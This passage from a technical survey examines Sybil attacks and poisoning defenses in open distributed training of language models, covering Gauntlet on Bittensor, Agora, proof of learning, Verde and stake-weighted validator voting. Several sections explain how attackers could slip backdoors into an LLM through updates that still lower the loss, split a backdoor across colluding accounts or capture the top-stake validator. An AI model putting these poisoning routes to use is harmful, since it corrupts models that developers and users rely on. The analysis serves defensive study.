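Tertulino and colleagues added independent noise to each Sybil's update, with σ times the spread of the random update that the Sybils shared. The expected similarity between two Sybils is then 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1. The table shows the model's score with ten hospitals and ten Sybils.

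| Rule | Identical updates | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Krum | below 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| FoolsGold | 0.89 | 0.89 | failed | 0.89 |

At σ = 1, the Sybils resembled one another less than the honest hospitals did, so FoolsGold gave the hospitals less weight. With only five Sybils, the attacker held all the weight within 16 rounds of starting the attack, and the score fell to 0.46. An attacker who knows which of these rules the server uses can choose updates that defeat it.

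Similar data among honest participants is therefore a problem for FoolsGold, although it helps median-style rules. In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold still worked when all honest participants drew from the same data, because small random batches made their updates differ. Large batches or many local steps would remove much of that randomness, so FoolsGold is probably poorly suited to open runs that assign random shards of one dataset.

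The server also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of updates. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) adapts the idea to peer-to-peer training in a method called SybilWall.

### Making identities costly

The alternative is to make each additional identity cost something. The table compares the main methods for a system with 70 honest participants.

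| Method | What it assumes | What an attacker needs to match 70 participants | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | An honest authority can tell parties apart | 70 approvals by fraud or bribery, or the authority's signing key | Approved participants attack |
| Proof of personhood | Nobody can get two credentials | 70 people willing to lend theirs | People sell access, or software passes the test |
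| Social network | Attackers have few honest friends | A number of friendships that depends on the method | Trust is easy to win, or the network has weak links |
| Computing power | Parties have similar machines | 70 times the smallest machine allowed | One party owns or rents many machines |
| Stake | No attacker can afford a large share | As many tokens as the 70 hold together | A rich party attacks |

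*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions limiting how many newcomers may join per round. This slows an attacker down, but at five newcomers per round, an attacker who fills every place still has 70 accounts after 14 rounds.

### Whitelists

According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely. It works only if the authority gives each party exactly one certificate.

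Checking identities is realistic for hospitals because public bodies already license them. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, an authority checks each hospital's license and signs a digital credential. A program on a blockchain registers updates only from accounts with a valid credential, and the server ignores all others. The program rejected all 15,785 updates that Sybils tried to register, and the model scored 0.87 with or without an attack, even when Sybils made up 60% of the accounts. This result follows from the design as long as the authority is honest and nobody steals its signing key, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

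The credential does not show how a hospital will behave. When the two largest hospitals reversed their labels, scores in three runs were 0.81, 0.22 and 0.20 with the credential check and plain averaging. Replacing the average with the median kept the score at 0.89. The two defenses complement each other because the credential check keeps attackers in the minority and the median limits the damage a minority can do.

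The check took little computing time. At the prices the researchers assumed, fees for ten hospitals totaled $28 per round on Ethereum's main network and $0.14 on a network that bundles transactions.

Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. For example, a system that allows one account per internet address depends on the organizations that hand out addresses. Douceur warned that unrelated changes to such a scheme can remove the protection. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) noted in *SybilGuard* that attackers can also take over unused addresses or control thousands of hacked computers.

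### Proof of personhood

An open run has no list of licensed participants, but it could limit each person to one account. The oldest test for whether a visitor is human, the CAPTCHA, uses a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. Yu and colleagues described how attackers can get around it without AI by posting the puzzles on their own website, where visitors must solve them to get in.

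*aCAPTCHA* (2026) notes that AI models have beaten both text and image CAPTCHAs, so websites now look for unusual behavior instead of setting puzzles meant to be too hard for computers. *HLL* (2026) introduced a benchmark that tests AI agents on the checks real services use before account creation, form submission and transactions. Even a perfect CAPTCHA would only slow an attacker down, since one person can solve many puzzles.

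*aCAPTCHA* proposes the reverse of a CAPTCHA, a timed test that AI agents can pass and humans can't. This might keep people out of a system meant for agents, but one owner could still run many agents.

Stronger schemes try to ensure that each person enrolls only once. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses tools that distinguish real people online while protecting their privacy. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that in October 2026 the company World launched tools for banks that combine a check for a live person with cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents.

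The ability to solve puzzles doesn't get an AI agent past this kind of biometric check. However, a check at enrollment doesn't show who controls the account afterward. An attacker can pay 70 people to enroll and then run all 70 accounts with software. Counting people also suits training poorly, because an honest volunteer may have one GPU or 50.

### Networks of trust

SybilGuard uses friendships instead of an authority. An attacker can invent any number of accounts and link them to one another, but it can link one to an honest participant only by persuading that person. Yu and colleagues call a link between a fake account and an honest participant an attack edge.

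In SybilGuard, each participant sends a route of fixed length through the network. Every account forwards routes according to a fixed table, so two routes that arrive over the same link also leave over the same link. An honest participant accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Sybils' routes can reach honest accounts only over attack edges, which are the links between Sybil and honest accounts. Routes that enter over the same attack edge merge, and each merged path has room for only a limited number of names. In a simulated network of a million honest users, SybilGuard accepted nearly 2,000 Sybils per attack edge, so about 500 attack edges were enough for Sybils to outnumber honest users.

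*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of Sybils accepted per attack edge to about ten, so an attacker would need nearly 100,000 friendships with honest users to outnumber a million of them. The paper also proves that no method based on the same property of social networks can do much better.

Sybil defenses based on social networks rely on fast mixing, which means that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in the network. The SybilLimit researchers found fast mixing in three real networks with up to nearly a million members, where 10 to 20 steps were enough. But *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) concludes from later measurements that it may not hold everywhere. Mixing improved greatly when researchers deleted the members with the fewest links, as the SybilGuard evaluation had done. *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath,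 Gummadi and Mislove, 2010) found that these defenses in effect look for a close-knit community around a trusted member, so honest people in other communities can look like Sybils.

Real Sybils may not form a separate cluster. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) studied fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren and found that most had no links to other fake accounts. This is evidence against using ordinary online friendships to defend against Sybils, but it counts less against SybilGuard's original design, which requires strong trust, such as between relatives or colleagues.

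Open training runs usually bring together strangers, so they have no such network to use. Peer-to-peer training comes closer, because under clipped gossip an attacker's influence depends on the weight of its links to honest participants, and creating more accounts behind the same link does not increase it.

### Computing power

Training work can serve as the computational puzzle in Douceur's test for fake accounts. His test requires all accounts to be challenged at the same time, so that an attacker can't use one machine to answer for each in turn. A training run with a central server comes closer to meeting this condition than the networks he considered, because the server can require all accounts to deliver work in the same round.

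The condition of equal resources is harder to meet. If one home GPU is enough to join, an attacker with 70 of them can run 70 accounts. The attacker can also rent the GPUs for only as long as the attack lasts. Requiring eight GPUs per account would make each Sybil eight times as expensive, but it would also exclude most volunteers.

Each account also has to do different work, or the attacker can compute one update and send 70 slightly altered copies. Organizers can assign each account its own data and check that the account used it. Gauntlet also has to deal with duplicate registrations. An attacker who does all the required work can still add a backdoor.

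### Splitting and pooling stake

If voting weight is proportional to stake, a participant i in a system with stakes s₁ to sₙ has the weight

sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Splitting a stake among several accounts doesn't change its total weight. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019) call a rule with this property sybil-proof. They studied how a blockchain should divide rewards among parties that contribute computing power, but the same arithmetic applies to stake.

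Designers may want to keep rich parties from dominating, for example by capping each account's weight or basing it on the square root of the account's stake. Both changes reward splitting a stake across several accounts. Suppose that 70 honest participants hold 100 tokens each, and an account needs at least one token. The table shows the weight of an attacker with 100 tokens and how many tokens it would need for half of the total weight.

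| Weight of an account | Attacker's share with one account | Share with 100 accounts | Tokens needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stake | 1.4% | 1.4% | 7,000 |
| Square root of stake | 1.4% | 12.5% | 700 |
| Stake, capped at 10 tokens | 1.4% | 12.5% | 700 |
| Square of stake | 1.4% | 0.01% | 837 |

If each account's weight is capped or is the square root of its stake, the attacker needs only a tenth of the honest participants' stake. The honest participants could split their tokens too, but if everyone does that, weight is proportional to stake again. Giving every account one vote, as an ordinary median does, is the most extreme form of a cap. A system that relies on stake therefore has to weight by stake in its aggregation rule too, for instance by taking the value with half of the stake on either side.

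Weighting participants by the square of their stake removes the incentive to split a stake among several identities, but it rewards concentration. Two parties with 100 tokens each would double their combined weight by merging. Chen and colleagues proved that the proportional rule is the only one that pays out the full reward, ignores participants' names and gives them no incentive to split or merge, if they care only about their average reward.

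Even making weight proportional to stake doesn't limit how much weight one party can buy, so the protection depends on how widely the tokens are spread. The cost of an attack also depends on what happens to the stake afterward. An attacker that gets its tokens back loses only the use of them while they were staked, plus any fall in their value. Confiscating the stake costs the attacker more, but it requires proof of misconduct, which is hard to get when a harmful update looks like an honest one.

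Stake measures how much wealth a validator has at risk. It gives the validator a reason to protect the value of the tokens, but it doesn't measure honesty or skill. When votes are weighted by stake, a careless validator with 1,000 tokens outvotes nine careful ones with 100 each.

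## How do open training runs filter bad contributions?

Stake and identity checks can limit how many accounts an attacker holds, but they don't show whether an account's updates improve the model, so an open training run has to judge the updates separately. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that does this to decide whose updates enter the model and how much each participant earns. Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens, and anyone can register without approval.

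### One round of Gauntlet

At the start of a round, all participants hold the same model θ. Each trains its own copy, compresses the resulting pseudo-gradient Δₚ and uploads it to online storage during a short window at the end of the round. A validator then tests how much the update from participant p lowers the loss:

LossScore(Δₚ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − β · Δₚ, D)

Here L(θ, D) is the model's loss on D, a random sample of the training data. The test step β is smaller than the normal training step because a single update is noisier than an average of many. Bant uses almost the same formula with trusted data, but in an open run on public text, the validator can draw D from the training set.

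Loss scores vary a great deal from round to round, even for a participant that never changes its method. They are more reliable for comparing participants within one round. The validator therefore tests a few randomly chosen participants each round, ranks them by loss score, and uses the ranking to update each one's long-term rating, called its LossRating. It calculates this rating with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games that works much like chess ratings.

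Because everyone can read the uploads, a participant could copy somebody else's update before the window closes, or submit one update from several accounts. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each account its own portion of data in every round. The validator compares the update's effect on the assigned data with its effect on random data and keeps a running score:

μₚ ← γ · μₚ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δₚ, assigned) − LossScore(Δₚ, random))

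The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps less. γ sets how slowly μₚ changes. An update usually helps most on the data used to compute it. If an honest participant passes 80% of these tests, its μₚ settles around 0.6. A copied update wasn't computed from the copier's assigned data, so it passes about half the time and the copier's μₚ stays near 0.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of participants. An upload has to arrive on time and in the right format. Each participant also sends two values from each block of the model's parameters, N values in total, so that the validator can compare them with its own copy:

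SyncScore = (1/(α · N)) · Σ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(participant)|

Each round moves every parameter up or down by the step size α, so the score is roughly the number of steps between the two copies, and the limit is 3. Whenever a participant fails any of the quick checks, the validator multiplies the participant's μₚ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce μₚ to 24% of its former value. These checks catch broken or slow machines but do little against an attacker, who can keep a correct copy of the model, report the right values from it and still upload a harmful update.

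At the end, the validator multiplies the two long-term measures:

PeerScoreₚ = μₚ · LossRatingₚ

A participant's share of the reward is

(PeerScoreₚ − lowest)² / Σ (PeerScoreₖ − lowest)²

where "lowest" is the lowest score in the run and the sum covers all participants. The 15 participants with the highest scores each get a weight of 1/15 in the model update, and the rest get none. Everyone downloads those 15 updates, scales them to the same length, averages them and moves each parameter by α in the direction of the average.

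### Templar-1B and Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues first used Gauntlet to train Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, over 20,000 rounds. The validators scored five participants per round. The finished model did about as well as one the researchers trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and Templar-1B scored 59.2 on a set of easy science questions, against 58.9 for the conventional model. The open run may have used more data, though. Participants could process more than the standard 400,000 tokens per round, so the total could be anywhere from 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

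Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens with contributions from at least 70 accounts. Lidin and colleagues report that it scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, compared with 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text. This lead came from a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, including instructions, which raised Covenant-72B's score from 62.5. It still scored lower on HellaSwag, with 80.6 against 84.3. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards, though an impressive one for strangers on ordinary internet connections.

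Neither account reports a deliberate, coordinated attack. In the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 accounts submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of these entered the model. The published figures don't show how many of the other 7.5 came from cheats, participants with faulty machines or simply weaker competitors. For the earlier system, the researchers simulated one participant that trained on twice the usual amount of data and another that had fallen three rounds behind. LossRating distinguished both from a normal participant. This tested whether Gauntlet recognizes good and bad work when nobody is trying to deceive it.

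The quality of the two models is weak evidence of security. It shows that nobody ruined them, but a run with a poor filter would produce an equally good model if no one seriously attacked it. Benchmarks would also probably miss a backdoor.

### Buying seats in the average

Lidin and colleagues made rewards proportional to the square of an account's lead over the lowest score, so that somebody with ten GPUs would register one strong account instead of ten weak ones. An account with a ten-point lead earns ten times the combined reward of ten accounts with one-point leads. But scores don't rise in proportion to GPUs, because LossRating depends on how often a participant beats the others. Pooling ten GPUs earns more only if it raises the account's lead by a factor of more than √10, or about 3.2, and a participant that already wins most comparisons can't improve that much.

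Subtracting the lowest score also lets an attacker increase its reward by adding an account that contributes nothing. Suppose three participants score 12, 11 and 10, and rewards are proportional to the square of each participant's lead over the lowest score. The leads are 2, 1 and 0, so the middle participant receives 20% of the reward. If it registers a second account that scores 0, the leads become 12, 11 and 10, and its share rises to 33%. In a large run, there may already be enough accounts near zero that adding another would not help.

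An attacker who wants influence over the model has a stronger reason to split into several accounts, because each of the 15 seats has equal weight and eight make a majority. For Templar-1B, a single H100 GPU could finish the standard workload with time to spare, so eight competitive accounts might have needed only eight H100s, or several times that if rivals were using more than one each. Covenant-72B took more hardware to attack. Each participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs, so a majority of nine out of 17 seats would have required at least 72. But the run had room for 20 contributors per round and averaged only 17, so a newcomer with acceptable updates often didn't have to displace anyone.

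Attackers may need fewer than eight seats to outweigh the honest participants. Scaling gives all updates the same length, but honest updates partly cancel out when added, while identical ones do not. Suppose ten honest updates have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to one another. Their sum has a length of √(10 + 90 × 0.1), or about 4.4. Five attackers who all send the same update contribute a length of 5, so they outweigh the honest participants with only a third of the seats.

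Updates of equal length can still differ in how much they influence each parameter. Suppose every update has length 1. If honest participants spread theirs evenly over a million values, each value is 0.001, and 14 participants who agree completely add up to 0.014 per value. A fifteenth participant that puts its entire update into 5,000 values can match that sum in all of them. Robust rules such as the coordinate-wise median would limit this, but they work badly with compressed updates. In Templar-1B, the fixed step α at least keeps any parameter from moving far in one round. Covenant-72B has no such fixed step. Its participants scale each update relative to the median length, which prevents one very large update from dominating but doesn't stop an attacker from concentrating its update on a few parameters.

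### Harmful updates that lower the loss

Gauntlet pays for useful updates, but a useful update can also be harmful. Suppose an attacker trains properly on its assigned data but also trains on some poisoned documents. The update lowers the loss on the assigned data, and lowers it slightly less on random data, so it passes both tests. If the attacker also processes twice the usual amount of clean text, it will probably rank above most honest participants and be paid well for an update that plants a backdoor.

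An attacker doesn't need much poisoned data. Souly and colleagues backdoored a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, or about 416,000 tokens, which is roughly what one Templar-1B participant processed in one of the run's 20,000 rounds. Compression, scaling and averaging could make the attack harder, but the loss test probably wouldn't stop it, because the validator's random sample is very unlikely to contain the trigger.

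Testing updates one at a time is also a weakness when attackers cooperate. Several participants could each contribute part of a backdoor. Each part would do nothing on its own and would pass the validator's loss test, which wouldn't show the parts' combined effect.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge two remaining risks. The scoring system may fail to detect a malicious participant, and a single bad update may enter the model before the validator can reduce its sender's weight. Their example of the second risk is an extremely large update, which scaling handles. Other bad updates can still get in because the validator tests so few participants. If it tests five out of 25 in each round, a participant waits five rounds between tests on average and has an 11% chance of going ten rounds without one. An attacker could earn a high rating through honest work and then submit bad updates. The quick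 checks cover the current top 15 participants in every round, but only for punctuality, format and synchronization.

Similarly, the test that compares assigned and random data shows whether an update favors the account's assigned data, but not how much work went into the update. An attacker with ten accounts could try to train one update on a common set of text plus a little of each account's assigned data, then submit ten slightly different versions. Whether this works depends on how large the assigned portions are and how noisy the validator's measurements are.

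### The validator with the most stake

Bittensor combines several validators' scores to set payments. But in the 2025 Gauntlet design, only the validator with the most stake publishes the list of the top 15 and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model that newcomers load. Lidin and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggest that later versions could decentralize both tasks.

Until then, whoever controls that validator can bypass every test. They could fill the list with their own accounts or give newcomers a backdoored checkpoint. If participants ignored the list, their models would diverge from the validator's and they would lose their rewards. Other validators can read the same uploads and repeat the loss tests, so they might notice an implausible list, but the published design describes no way for them to overrule it. An attacker may therefore find it easier to acquire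 the largest stake, or to break into one machine, than to earn eight places on the list with good updates.

Communication is also more centralized than the registration rules suggest. All updates pass through commercial cloud storage, so participants do not have to connect directly to each other and each upload gets a reliable time stamp, but the run depends on the storage provider.

### Repeating the work

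A checker can test whether a participant computed an update correctly, rather than whether the update helps. Repeating every training step would double the computing needed for the run, while a loss test takes much less. If each of its four loss measurements used 10,000 tokens, testing one Templar-1B update would take about 3% of the computing needed to repeat the standard workload.

The checker can cut the cost of recomputation by repeating only a random sample of updates and banning any participant whose result doesn't match, as Gorbunov and colleagues did in 2022. For a run like Covenant-72B, one extra machine with eight B200 GPUs could repeat one of the 17 updates in each round, adding about 6% to the computing bill. A single bad update would escape notice 94% of the time. An attacker who sent 12 bad updates would have about an even chance of getting caught, and one who sent 38 would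 have a 90% chance. The ban deters attackers only if a new account is expensive, and it doesn't remove their earlier bad updates from the model.

Covenant-72B's compression would make such checks difficult. Each participant keeps the part of its pseudo-gradient that it didn't send and adds most of it to the next one. To repeat an update, a checker would need this remainder, which has one value for each of the model's 72.7 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, uploading it would take about three hours over the 110-megabit connection that Lidin and colleagues assume, while a round lasts about 21 minutes. The checker would also need the internal state of the participant's optimizer, the program that turns gradients into training steps.

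In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer keeps a record of its work and a checker repeats only parts of the work. The record includes saved copies of the model, and one copy of a 72-billion-parameter model is about 145 gigabytes at two bytes per value. An attacker can also try to forge the record. As with TOPLOC, the checker has to tolerate small rounding differences between chips, so the attacker can try to construct a sequence of copies that stays within this tolerance without doing the training. A stricter tolerance makes forgery harder but rejects honest work more often.

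Verde, from the company Gensyn, uses refereed delegation. At least two machines do the same job, and a referee steps in only if their results differ. The referee searches for the first step at which they disagree and repeats only that step. In a job of 1,000 steps, finding it takes about ten comparisons. The referee does little work, but running each job twice doubles the computation needed for training. The method works only if honest machines produce identical results and each job has at least one honest machine. If one attacker owns a fifth of all machines and the organizer picks pairs at random, about 4% of jobs go to two of the attacker's machines, which can return the same false result.

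Lidin and colleagues object to proof of learning and Verde because they require participants to follow a fixed procedure exactly. Gauntlet allows participants to use more data, change their settings or improve the software, and in the first half of the Templar-1B run the loss fell faster than in conventional training. But participants with this freedom can also add poisoned documents without breaking any rule.

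If a checker exactly recomputes a machine's work on its assigned data, any document the machine added would change the result and expose the machine. But if the poison is already in the assigned data, the correct result contains the backdoor. Every honest machine will produce the same update, so the referee will have no dispute to settle and a random check will pass. The poisoned answers that Blagoev and colleagues used in shared reinforcement learning earned full rewards for a related reason.

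| Method | Extra computing | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss test (Gauntlet) | Small | Copied, useless or openly harmful updates | Useful updates that carry a backdoor |
| Random recomputation | The share of work repeated | Incorrect updates, often after several rounds | Poison in the assigned data, occasional bad updates |
| Proof of learning | The share of work repeated, plus storage | Training that doesn't match its record | Poison in the recorded data, good forgeries |
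| Refereed delegation (Verde) | At least as much as the training | Incorrect results, if one machine is honest | Poison in the assigned data, colluding machines |

An organizer could close some of these gaps by filtering the dataset, assigning the data, recomputing a sample of updates and using loss tests for the rest. Participants would then have much less freedom than Gauntlet offers.

### Checks at the door

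*Agora*'s organizers put most of their defenses at the point where contributors join. Each contributor trains only one stage of the model, Pluralis-8B, so none produces a whole-model update that a validator could test separately.

The gatekeeper service, which Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer, verifies the software and checks each machine's memory, its connection speed and whether other machines can reach it. An approved machine receives a short-lived signed credential. Other machines refuse connections without one, so the organizers can expel a participant by not renewing its credential.

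The run admitted at most 60 outside contributors at a time. In 40 days the service received more than 3.3 million requests from 612 internet addresses and accepted 695 requests. It turned away 89% of requests because the run was full. Fewer than 0.5% failed for reasons such as outdated or altered software, a closed network port or an invalid access token, so the software check accounted for only a small share of the recorded rejections.

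Much of the protection against bad contributions depends on this check, because the later steps rely on contributors to be honest. Every 20 training steps, the copies of a stage average 5% of their parameters, weighting each copy by the number of examples its machine has processed. A single Byzantine participant can move a plain weighted average like this one to any value, and each machine reports its own example count. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a machine has joined, they have no direct way to confirm that it does the work it was admitted to do. Its owner could try to pass the check with the approved software and then run something else.

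Several features would slow such an attacker down. A newcomer with an outdated copy of the model gets no weight in the average for its first 500 steps, or about eight hours at the run's average pace. The organizers added this delay to keep old parameters out of the model, but it also makes each new account less useful to an attacker. Only the organizers' machines calculate the averages and run the first and last stages. Automatic alerts also warn the organizers if the loss or gradients suddenly grow. These alerts could reveal crude sabotage, but a backdoor wouldn't trigger them.

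In each of the five middle stages, 12 of the 16 machines still belonged to contributors and four to the organizers. An attacker who controlled nine of those 12 would hold a majority in that stage, but the Authorizer assigns machines to stages, so the attacker couldn't simply choose to put them all together. Avraham and colleagues tested the averaging step by disconnecting machines in the middle of an exchange, and it recovered well, but a machine that disconnects is much easier to handle than one that stays and sends false parameters.

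Both large open runs had ended by late 2026. Pluralis-8B finished on June 23, and Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, has left Bittensor. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, was still in training when Lidin and colleagues published their results in March, but its organizers accept only whitelisted participants.

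## Does stake-weighted voting keep scores honest?

Gauntlet's validators can disagree about how useful a participant's work is, so Bittensor combines their scores before paying participants. Its formula, Yuma Consensus, gives each validator influence in proportion to its stake. The formula protects only the payments, since a single validator chose which updates entered the model.

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each with its own task, validators and paid participants. Covenant-72B came from a subnet named Templar. Some other blockchain networks pay for services that software can verify, such as storing a file. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains that scoring AI work involves more judgment, which makes collusion harder to detect because a dishonest score can look like a difference of opinion.

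### A median weighted by stake

In each round of about 72 minutes, every validator divides a total weight of 1 among the participants it scores. Sᵢ is validator i's share of the stake, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to participant j. The consensus weight for that participant is

W̄ⱼ = the highest weight w for which validators with at least half of the stake gave j at least w

This is a median that counts stake instead of validators. The blockchain lowers any weight above W̄ⱼ to W̄ⱼ and leaves smaller weights unchanged. The participant's pay is then proportional to

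Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ · min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ)

Validators as a group earn as much as the participants they score. Under the default settings, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake times the total weight it keeps after this clipping, so it earns less if it scores anyone above the consensus. Bittensor smooths the result over time, with the latest round counting for 10%, so the penalty takes effect gradually.

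Suppose colluding validators give an accomplice 0.9 and an honest participant 0.1, while honest validators do the reverse. If the colluders hold 40% of the stake, that is too little to support a weight above 0.1 for the accomplice, so the blockchain cuts their 0.9 to 0.1. Each colluder is left with a total weight of 0.2, while the honest validators keep all of theirs and earn five times as much per staked token.

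If the colluders hold 51% of the stake, their 0.9 stands and the honest validators' weights are clipped instead. The colluders can also give the honest participant a weight of zero. Less than half of the stake then supports any positive weight for that participant, so it earns nothing.

| Colluders' stake | Weights they give (accomplice, honest participant) | Accomplice's share of participants' pay | Colluders' share of validators' pay |
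|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.9, 0.1 | 15% | 12% |
| 51% | 0.9, 0.1 | 84% | 84% |
| 51% | 1, 0 | 100% | 91% |

Even at 40%, the attack raises the accomplice's share of the pay from the 10% it deserves by the honest validators' scores to 15%, because the formula lowers excessive scores without raising unfairly low ones. Without clipping, the accomplice would get 42%.

Rewards also affect later votes because recipients can stake them. In the first case, the colluders and their accomplice hold 40% of the stake but receive only about 13% of the rewards. If everyone stakes what they earn, the group's influence shrinks each round, but it grows if the group holds 51% of the stake.

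### Why disagreement helps colluders

Honest validators rarely agree as closely as in this example. Suppose they hold 60% of the stake and their scores vary around an average. The colluders, who hold the other 40%, need support from only another 10% of the stake to raise their accomplice's consensus weight. The most generous honest validators, with a sixth of the honest stake, can supply that unintentionally. If the colluders give an honest participant zero, its consensus weight needs support from five sixths of the honest stake, so it drops to a level that all honest validators except the harshest, with a sixth of the honest stake, would accept.

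If honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 times the average, the consensus weight is about 1.39 times the honest average for the accomplice and about 0.61 times for the honest participant. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* also relies on honest outliers to form a majority.

Bittensor measured the combined effect in simulated networks of 512 parties, 64 of them validators. The colluders could choose the scores that served them best. The simulations tested what share of the real value honest participants had to supply to keep 60% of the stake.

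When honest scores didn't vary, the honest side had to supply 60% of the value to keep its 60% of the stake, so the colluders gained nothing by lying. The required share rose to 67% when the standard deviation of honest scores was 0.2 times their average, and to 73% when it was 0.4 times. In the last case, colluders who supply only 27% of the value can keep 40% of the stake.

Bittensor describes this as an attack with 40% of the stake and 30% of the value. A group that supplies at least that much can gain stake until it has a majority. The spread on real subnets is typically between 0.2 and 0.4 times the average, so the weakness isn't limited to unusual cases. In *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, Luus, Steeves and colleagues found that an earlier version of the formula, which used a stake-weighted average instead of a median, allowed a similar attack with 40% of the stake and 25%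 of the value.

Changing the settings helps only a little. The honest side had to supply 78% of the value without the penalty on validators, instead of 73%, and 82% when validators received no share of the rewards, because colluding validators then had no rewards to lose. Raising the required majority from 50% to 60% of the stake hurts an honest side with 55%, because it can no longer confirm a score without the colluders. Lowering the requirement to 40% lets smaller groups push through false scores.

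The simulations come from the network's own developers and assume that stake changes hands only through rewards. In practice, a rich attacker could buy a majority stake instead of earning it slowly. They also assume that every honest validator actually evaluates the participants, which costs money.

### Copying instead of scoring

Yuma Consensus pays a validator best when its scores match the consensus exactly. Suppose two participants do equally good work. Validators with one third of the stake score them 0.6 and 0.4, validators with another third score them 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest give each 0.5. The consensus weight is 0.5 for both. For a validator that submitted 0.6 and 0.4, clipping lowers the 0.6 to 0.5, which leaves a total of 0.9. A validator that submitted 0.5 for both keeps a total of 1 and earns 11% more per token.

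A validator can find these winning scores without evaluating anyone. It can read the other validators' published scores, calculate the stake-weighted median and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that many large validators have done this, and that they earned more per token than honest ones. They also saved the cost of evaluation.

Copied scores may be accurate, but they add no independent judgment. If most validators copy, a few honest ones do all the evaluation. Copying can also help colluders. Suppose an accomplice earns a weight of 0.9 through good work and then stops working. Honest validators with 40% of the stake lower its weight to 0.1, but colluders with 30% keep it at 0.9, and copiers with the remaining 30% repeat the last consensus. Since 60% of the stake still supports 0.9, the accomplice keeps its weight in every later round, even though the colluders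 hold well under half of the stake.

### Keeping scores secret for a while

Bittensor's remedy is to hide new scores until copying them is no longer useful. This method is called commit-reveal. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), from the foundation that developed the network, describes the original version:

1. The validator chooses its scores and a random number. It submits a hash of both, a short code from which nobody can work out the scores.
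2. After a delay, it publishes the scores and the random number.
3. The blockchain calculates the hash again and accepts the scores only if it matches. Otherwise, the validator's previous scores stay in force.

Without the random number, identical scores would produce the same hash. A copier could then recognize a hash it had seen before and look up the scores behind it.

Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the current version, in which validators encrypt their scores. Nobody, including the validator that submitted them, can read the scores until an outside service publishes a certain random value. The blockchain then decrypts them automatically, so a validator can't see the others' scores and then withhold its own.

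Opentensor tested the idea with real scores and stakes from 30 subnets over about two days in May 2024. It added a simulated validator that held 5% of the stake and always copied the latest visible consensus. In 20 of the subnets, a delay of 1.2 to 22.8 hours, depending on the subnet, was enough to push the copier's pay per token below the median validator's. In the other ten, no delay that Opentensor tried was enough.

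Copying can be worthwhile even when it earns less than the median validator does, because the copier's alternative is to delegate its tokens to an honest validator, which by default kept 18% of the proceeds at the time. Copying therefore stops making sense only when it earns less than 82% of the median validator's pay, which didn't happen in any of the 30 subnets. In five subnets where the delay worked well, copiers still earned about 95% of the median. These figures also leave out the cost of evaluation, so an honest validator could be worse off than a copier even where its pay was higher.

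Opentensor's mathematical proof doesn't settle the matter either, because it relies on a constructed case. In that case, the right scores switch at random between two states each round, so old scores are wrong half the time. Honest scoring then earns more than copying in a single round if evaluation is cheap enough. But if participants' performance hardly changes, old scores stay accurate and copying still pays. Bittensor therefore advises subnet owners to design tasks that require constant improvement.

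With longer delays, good newcomers also take longer to earn a score, and the network may remove them before they do. On most subnets, delays of more than six hours brought little further benefit.

A second measure, called liquid alpha, changes how quickly validators' pay responds to their scores for each participant. Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) reports that liquid alpha shortened the necessary delay on eight subnets, including one where it fell from 15 rounds to seven. But in a simulation with a small change in performance, liquid alpha started to help the copier after eight rounds.

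None of this prevents deliberate collusion. Validators who trust one another can agree on their scores in private before they encrypt them.

### Paying for agreement when there is no right answer

Commit-reveal is best suited to tasks whose results eventually show who was right, such as weather forecasts. For tasks without a clear answer, such as judging summaries, Opentensor suggested peer prediction. This family of methods pays validators according to how well their reports predict or match one another's. In one version, two validators judge some of the same answers, and their payment for each shared answer is

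agreement on the shared answer − agreement on two different answers

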